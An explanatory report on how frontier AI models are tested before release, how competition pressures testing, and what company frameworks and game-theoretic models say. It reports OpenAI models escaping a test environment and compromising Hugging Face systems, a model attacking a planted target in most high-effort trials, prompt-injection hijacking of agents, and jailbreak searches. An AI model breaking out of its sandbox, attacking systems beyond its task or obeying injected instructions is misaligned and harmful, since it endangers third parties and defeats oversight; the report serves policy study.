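# Government and industry safety commitments and the testing of frontier AI models before release

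## What testing before release involves and why competition can shorten it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and test each one for dangerous abilities before releasing it to customers or the public. A model that can repair software can also help someone break into it, and one that can troubleshoot a virology experiment may help someone with harmful aims complete one. The tests also cover how the model behaves when it works unattended and the company's safeguards, such as filters, access limits and protections against theft.

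Testing a model before release takes weeks, expert staff and computing power, and a rival may launch in the meantime. Companies, industry groups and governments have therefore tried to secure minimum testing, meaning a set of tests that a company must finish before release, with enough time and access to run them, whatever its rivals do. It is hard to tell whether any of these efforts has changed what companies release, when they release it or to whom.

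### One model, from training to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The decisive test results came four weeks earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of two risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. Each threshold is a level of ability that should lead to stronger safeguards or a halt. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

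Testers usually start with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a score. In one, Astra was given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scored 100% at producing working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company suspected that the score was too high, because in one case Astra had failed to use the flaw it was given and had instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI built a second set from flaws that became public after the training data ended. Its security experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. After 29 hours Astra had broken into a browser build, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. A company in a hurry could have stopped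 at the benchmark score or the first browser result, both of which needed correcting.

The biological tests required as much judgement. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how to see whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology questions, above the cutoff of 31%, which is roughly the 80th percentile for expert virologists. On another test it scored 63%, below the cutoff of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. Counting refusals as correct answers, to avoid underrating the model, raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as "High" in biology, the lower of its two thresholds, and found no sign of "Critical" ability, the higher threshold, in four further tests of biological design.

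Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when it could take a forbidden shortcut. They became urgent in July, when other OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards took the hardest problems from the same kind of exercise and planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of trials at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in one unusual exercise reveal little about other work. OpenAI also had Astra redo, in simulation, more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's staff, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

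Testers then try to defeat the safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse, and OpenAI searches for jailbreaks mostly with other AI models. One measured part of that search for Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. It uncovered new ways to get help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it has since countered these methods. Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks. They received feedback on which layer of the defences had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

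Other evaluators outside the company and government measured Astra's dangerous abilities directly. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but broke none of the fully hardened targets. OpenAI considered this alongside its own experts' trials and still placed Astra at Critical. The nonprofit SecureBio received protected versions and one without refusals. A protected version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, also examined Astra but had limited time and could not complete part of its work.

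Anthropic also ran most of its evaluations in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which was published two days before Astra's launch. The card describes outside testers' findings as one contribution to the launch decision.

Executives make that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. For Astra, the group worked from a confidential report on the safeguards, and leadership judged them sufficient for launch. Outside testers can report alarming findings but have no vote. Consulting them is also optional under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, which says the company "may" seek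 the views of outside experts. Who prepares the evidence inside the company is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The last step is the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that a company usually publishes on the day of release. Readers outside OpenAI could examine the case for releasing Astra only once the model was out, when its card appeared on 3 September. Within three weeks, OpenAI had corrected the card's health scores, which came from a misconfigured test, and added a fuller account of what the behaviour tests could not establish.

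Some of the danger also arises before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a minimum requirement that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, for use by the company's own staff and for release to customers.

### What waiting costs

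A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, while the company goes on paying for staff and data centres. Astra's launch slipped by "a certain number of weeks", an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the same day OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) to explain the delay. A business choosing a coding model that day could buy Anthropic's newest model but not OpenAI's. A delay of two days may not matter much, but over two months customers can build their products around the rival's model, and some will not come back.

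Safety measures also use computing power that a company could sell or put into research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Such delays push back the next model as well as the current one. Investors add to the pressure, since they pay for expected growth and the company needs their money for its next round of training.

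A company that slows down cannot count on its rivals to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for one. Both companies slowed some releases, but neither stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Formal models of racing show when such reasoning leads every company to test less than it would like, and companies have reportedly shortened tests to meet a launch date.

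Developers have some commercial reasons to test their models. A firm that lets an AI agent read its email wants to know how easily a stranger's message could hijack the agent. On a set of such attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for its predecessor. A sales team can cite that result to customers. An insurer that covers businesses for damage done by their AI agents would also have reason to ask for similar evidence, or to charge less when it is available.

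But buyers and insurers care most about harm to the buyer. The victims of an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the company, and an insurer will price their losses only if someone it covers could be liable for them. Safeguards can also annoy customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Companies therefore have stronger commercial reasons to test for hijacked email than for help with weapons, so the weapons tests most need support from outside the market.

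### Five questions for every mechanism

That support could come from several sources. Safety frameworks are rules that companies write for themselves and publish. Pledges, or voluntary commitments, are public promises that the law doesn't require companies to make. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum bring competitors together to work out common practices. Government specialists can test a model at UK AISI or at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Laws can require testing or disclosure and punish companies that don't comply.

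The same five questions apply to each of them:

1. Who sets the minimum?
2. Who checks whether the company met it?
3. Who can delay a release?
4. What does a breach cost the company?
5. What effect on releases is known?

A company's own safety rules may not require new tests before every release. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 under an earlier version of its framework, which required new tests of catastrophic risk only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic wrote that new tests "were therefore not required", though it ran some automated ones voluntarily.

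*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a common set of questions, similar to those above, to six arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Rost's test for accountability is that outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The questions above about checking, delay and cost cover much of the same ground, but Rost's comparison cannot answer the question about effect. Voluntary commitments look weak in the comparison, but they also govern the most capable systems, so six cases cannot show whether the weakness comes from the difficulty of overseeing a very capable model or from the softness of rules that companies designed for themselves.

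### What can happen to a release, and the problem of proof

Testing or oversight can leave a release unchanged, add a safeguard, restrict the audience, delay the launch, or lead to a cancellation or withdrawal. Several of these can happen in one launch. OpenAI added live monitoring of Astra's actions, launched weeks late, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Anthropic releases one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is restricted to vetted users. Withdrawals are rarer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page, records that access to those two earlier models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

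Outsiders can rarely tell whether a mechanism caused an outcome, because they don't know what the company would have released without it. OpenAI has given at least two explanations for Astra's delay. On 7 August it tied the slowdown to its framework, which requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September its spokesperson was telling Fortune that everything had paused after the Hugging Face breach and that the company had then taken extra time over safety. OpenAI might well have postpone​d the launch after its models broke into another firm's systems even if it had no framework. The government does not seem to have ordered the delay, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Whether the company was also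 trying to avoid an order is unknown. By 18 August, during the episode that might have tested the framework, OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Estimates of how much a safety policy delays releases can be too high or too low. A company can credit its policy with a delay that it needed anyway to finish the product. It can also drop a plan early because it expects the model to fail a test, which leaves no late launch or customer complaints to count. Internal records from before the decision would help, as would comparisons of one company before and after a rule changed, or of two companies under different rules in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 look like such a pair, since both had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing and only OpenAI paused training. But their models, frameworks and test results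 also differed, and any of these could explain the pause.

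## What models of competition predict about safety testing

Suppose that companies A and B are each about to release a model, and that the two models are about equally good. Each company can run a long test of eight weeks or a short one of two. If both launch at the same time, each earns $100 million. If one launches six weeks ahead, it earns $130 million and the other earns $70 million. The short test misses more flaws, which raises the chance of a serious accident by four percentage points. An accident would cost the company behind it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so the short test carries an expected loss of $20 million. After subtracting that loss, the companies earn these amounts, in millions of dollars:

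| | B runs the long test | B runs the short test |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the long test | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 110 |
| A runs the short test | A 110, B 70 | A 80, B 80 |

Whatever B does, A earns $10 million more with the short test than with the long one. B faces the same figures, so both run the short test. Neither gets a head start, because both launch early, and each earns $80 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had run the long test.

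A company will keep the long test if the short one would cost it at least as much as an early release brings in. Let G be the gain from releasing early, L the expected accident cost that the long test avoids, F the penalty for skipping the test and q the chance of having to pay it. The condition is then:

qF + L ≥ G

In the example G is 30 and L is 20, so the expected penalty must be at least $10 million. A fine of $20 million is enough if an inspector catches half of all skipped tests, but the fine has to be $100 million if the inspector catches only one in ten. A lost contract or a forced withdrawal would work as well as a fine if it cost the company as much.

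L covers only the company's own losses from the accident. If the same accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the short test would cause $200 million of expected harm, and neither company would have a commercial reason to take that harm into account.

A long test also protects nobody if the company launches regardless of the result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, in races generally, evaluating risks loses much of its value when competition keeps a developer from holding back after a bad result. So the condition has to hold when the company decides how long to test, and again if the test finds a flaw that would take another two months to fix.

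### Trust and repeated launches

In the example, the short test earns A more whatever B does, so A has no use for information about B's plans. Those plans would matter if launching first brought in only $15 million extra, while launching last still cost $30 million because some buyers go to a third company. If B runs the long test, A then earns $100 million with the long test and $95 million with the short one. If B runs the short test, A earns $70 million with the long test and $80 million with the short one. A should run the long test if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

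Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put this reasoning in general form. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. If p is the chance that the rival cooperates, a company does better to cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating, or suffer more when everyone cheats. A fine lowers c and d. A customer who pays extra for a well-tested model raises a and b.

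Askell and colleagues add that modeling a single round makes the problem look harder than it is, because AI companies compete again at every launch. With the payoffs in the table, a company gains $10 million once by breaking an understanding that both will run long tests, but it loses $20 million at every later launch if its rival responds by running short tests from then on.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when such a threat is enough without any government. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a constant speed g, below full speed. Once the leading firm's technology passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and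 its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

The outcome then depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single number called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced, so all-out racing cannot last. Between the two cutoffs, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

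In that middle range, the threat of a race keeps both firms at the safe pace. If one breaks away, both race for good. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. However, it does nothing about dangers too small to hurt the firms' own profits.

### What rivals can see

A company can respond to a rival's broken promise only after noticing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can gain before the other responds. In the middle range, companies continue to show restraint only if the delay is short enough. An evaluator working inside a company, such as the nonprofit METR, could let the rival find out sooner by reporting on models before their release.

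Openness has a downside in other models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

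In the model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, µ is the maximum capability a team can have, and e measures how much a team minds a rival winning. When e is 1 and µ is 2, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. With two teams and the same values of e and µ, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. The risk is higher in the second case because a team that discovers a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead.

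*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this result depends on how the race is decided. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled two states racing for a military technology and gave the weaker one some chance of winning. In their model, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly decides the race. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to take risks, and this outweighs the extra risk they take when they learn they are close.

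These models disagree partly because their players have different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, then choose their precautions once, with no chance to respond to the others' choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace and can respond. A published benchmark score shows competitors how capable a company's model is, but doesn't help to enforce an agreement. A report that the company finished all eight weeks of testing does help, because it shows competitors that the company kept to the agreement.

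But better monitoring can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which each firm develops until it stops for good, and its rival may be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, but with moderate trust they may either stop at once or race to the end. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, a firm loses less by stopping first, because the other follows sooner, but it also loses less by waiting for the other to go first. Somewhat better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement, even though much better monitoring would restore it.

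### Pledges, penalties and the threat of a law

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a voluntary pledge can work better than a rule that binds every developer. In its model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. Working safely costs money and gives a speed of 1. Working unsafely is free and gives a higher speed, s, but brings a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

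When the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if p, the disaster risk, is below 1 − 1/s. But unsafe work spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), because the gain from beating a safe rival to the prize is so large. With s at 1.5, the developers' private and common interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33% they are collectively better off taking the risk, and above 78% they work safely without being made to. A regulator who punishes all unsafe work therefore does harm when the risk is low, and early in a technology's life the regulator may not know which range the risk falls in.

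Han and colleagues instead let each pair of developers pledge to work safely. If both pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes anyone who breaks the pledge by slowing them down. Developers who refuse to pledge aren't punished, but they are still at a disadvantage because those willing to pledge work unsafely against them. In simulations, this arrangement reduced unsafe work in the conflict zone without reducing it where the risk was low. It required effective punishment. When punishing a violator slowed both developers equally, some developers pledged and then broke their word.

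Those sanctions are harsh. In the main runs, they cut a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is closer to a long ban on releases than to a fine. The model's measure of the common good also includes only the developers, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could start an epidemic, risk-taking would be acceptable under a much smaller range of conditions.

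Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a pledge that only one company keeps. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and share the risk of a catastrophe. If they acted together, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.0025. A lab in a race would accept it only for a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because a delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race. If one lab nearly stops its research, its rivals slow somewhat and the probability falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three nearly stop.

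Gan applies this to the White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the condition for keeping a long test, an audit raises q, the chance of detection, but qF stays at zero as long as the penalty, F, is zero. Bad publicity could serve as a penalty, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

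In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about a company that slows down first. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across a wide range of mental work, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three teach. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small.

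The threat of a law can also make companies restrain themselves. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to prevent government rules, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists fear of costly regulation among the few profit motives for safe development. Han and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh all leave this threat out of their models, but the two-company example shows its weakness. Suppose a new law would cost each company $100 million, and one company's short test makes the law five percentage points more likely. That company expects to lose $5 million, half of the $10 million needed to change its decision. Its rival also expects to lose $5 million, but the company has no reason to count that loss. The threat would be stronger if the law spared companies that had kept the long test, since the whole cost would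 then fall on those that had not.

Companies may even want the law. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for common rules need not come from public spirit, because rules that bind everyone ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. When there are more than a certain number of competitors, firms in the model keep racing even when they expect that reaching the goal will do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway and lose its chance of winning.

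### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these results depend on a large reward for being first. Askell and colleagues concede that the reward may be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in other markets they often do better. In Gan's main scenario, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but a two-month lead multiplies them by only about 1.16. Halving the effect of a lead cuts the share of computing that goes to research from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. So if customers switch easily between models, companies should be much more willing to wait.

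In the models, the danger is also known, whereas a company tests its AI model largely to find out how dangerous it is. If managers in the example believe that the short test adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident, when it really adds four, they will put L at $5 million, and the expected penalty must be $25 million to keep them testing. Overconfidence is most likely where earlier tests were too short to find much, so short tests can lead a company to test even less.

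Companies also differ in how much they could lose from an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate, but acknowledges that a real race may have more players who invest unequally. If company A had a larger business to protect and stood to lose $1 billion in an accident, its expected loss from the short test would be $40 million. It would then run the long test even without a penalty, and even if B ran the short one. Liability can have the same effect, but Askell and colleagues point out that a firm has little financial reason to care about damages beyond what would bankrupt it, so it may neglect the worst accidents.

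Models of competition cannot establish what any company has done. Gan set the value of a lead so that the labs in the model would spend half their computing on research, and took the 75% risk from a published scenario, so neither figure is evidence about real labs. People also may not follow the incentives in the models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put people and language models through a race in which the unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to the risk of losing everything at the end. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, and the people varied more. Models of competition are useful for finding the conditions under which companies shorten testing. To learn whether a company met those conditions, an investigator would need the company's own estimates of how much it would lose from a delay, how likely an accident was and whether anyone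 would notice a skipped test.

### When competition makes testing better

Rivals can compete on safety if buyers can see it. Suppose half of the $30 million that an early launch brings in comes from banks and hospitals that refuse any model without the long test. G drops to $15 million, which is less than the $20 million expected accident cost, and both companies run the long test without a regulator requiring it. Askell and colleagues give this kind of demand, along with the damage an accident does to a company's reputation, as the standard economic reasons to make products safe. They doubt these incentives are enough for AI, partly because buyers can rarely judge a complex model for themselves.

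In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability. The weak teams take the risks, and in a large field a weak team seldom wins. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formulas give a disaster risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters far more than cutting corners (a high µ), and at low values of µ they raise it.

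A new competitor may help more if it isn't trying to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly backed project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms become more cautious in response.

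## What companies' own safety frameworks require before a release

A safety framework lets a company decide which tests to run, and how to respond to a bad result, before it is under pressure to launch. If the company follows its own rules, it will run a longer test even when a shorter one would be more profitable. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both have since rewritten their frameworks, so the requirements depend on the version.

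### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier company should do. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July, as current.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
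|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep filters, access controls, searches for jailbreaks and security at least as strong as now | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| New chemical or biological weapons: a model replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument, but for well-funded attackers |
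| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted model could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: AI replaces top research teams or dramatically speeds up their work | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test the models' behaviour and safeguards more deeply | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

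The last column lists results to achieve, while the middle one mostly lists activities. For automated research, for example, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but its own plan is to keep comprehensive logs and have AI search them for problems. The table has no row for cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although Anthropic may assess dangers beyond the four listed.

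Anthropic does not name the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and says it cannot yet give that detail. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. A new model needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic can therefore release a modest upgrade based on an existing report, much as the earlier rules allowed for Opus 4.1.

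Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it means for a release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already create. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

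Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but they receive the report at about the same time as the board, which normally gets it after the executives have approved it, so their criticism can arrive too late to affect the decision. Another outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

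### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI judged Astra under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it. The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. The company puts dangers it understands less well on a research list while it develops tests for them.

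Persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked, did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI argued that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The 2023 version had set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society as a whole must deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI from its part.

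OpenAI also changed its rule for release. It had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune reported. Under the 2025 version, it can release a model rated High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that it judged sufficient for that level of risk.

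Since the change, much depends on how well the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be in them, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The reviewer still found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI's own staff are using them.

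Other companies' frameworks have similar parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found recurring sections on dangerous abilities, protection against theft, safeguards on use, conditions for stopping, the timing of tests and revisions to the policy. These sections varied in strictness. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, required a company governance body to approve a written safety argument before a model past a threshold went on general release. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but in it Meta committed not to release a model rated high-risk and to stop developing one rated critical. In August 2025, xAI set a target for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted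 questions about chemical and biological weapons. A numerical target is easy to check, but a model can meet it and still answer the most dangerous question.

### One threshold, from measurement to release

Anthropic came close to its automated-research threshold in 2026, and assessing whether it had been met took far more judgement than reading a test score. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

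Doubling here means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. A doubled year would bring two successive ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. Choosing the normal year is difficult. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and with the pace it would expect today without that contribution, which nobody can observe.

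Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the situation as of 15 July and estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

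METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions on risk and to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts. The public therefore has a valuable independent opinion but lacks the evidence needed to check it.

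Anthropic's official position on whether it had met the threshold changed within days. In a prospectus amended on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's published findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded, with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to announce that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models.

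Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's pace. But the distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's required outside reviews, and most of its promises about competitors, apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has itself crossed the threshold. This leaves a gap in the rules when a company has crossed the threshold without any such model. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

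The threshold did not hold back Mythos 5.2. Even if the model had clearly crossed it, Anthropic's plan called for more security research, logging and testing, not an automatic halt. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay proactive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The November finding may have influenced the decision, but the policy does not require such a delay when a model crosses the threshold.

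Anthropic had also revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report described. The July revision made clear that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. This revision has a sound reason, since Anthropic wants the threshold to apply to self-reinforcing progress. Still, Anthropic was changing the definition when, on METR's figures, the company was close to meeting the threshold.

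### How the promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The promise remained in place for more than two years. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

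Anthropic was already loosening the terms around the promise. In October 2024 it reclassified a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching the threshold would prompt further tests instead of stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from many people getting around a model's filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that risk.

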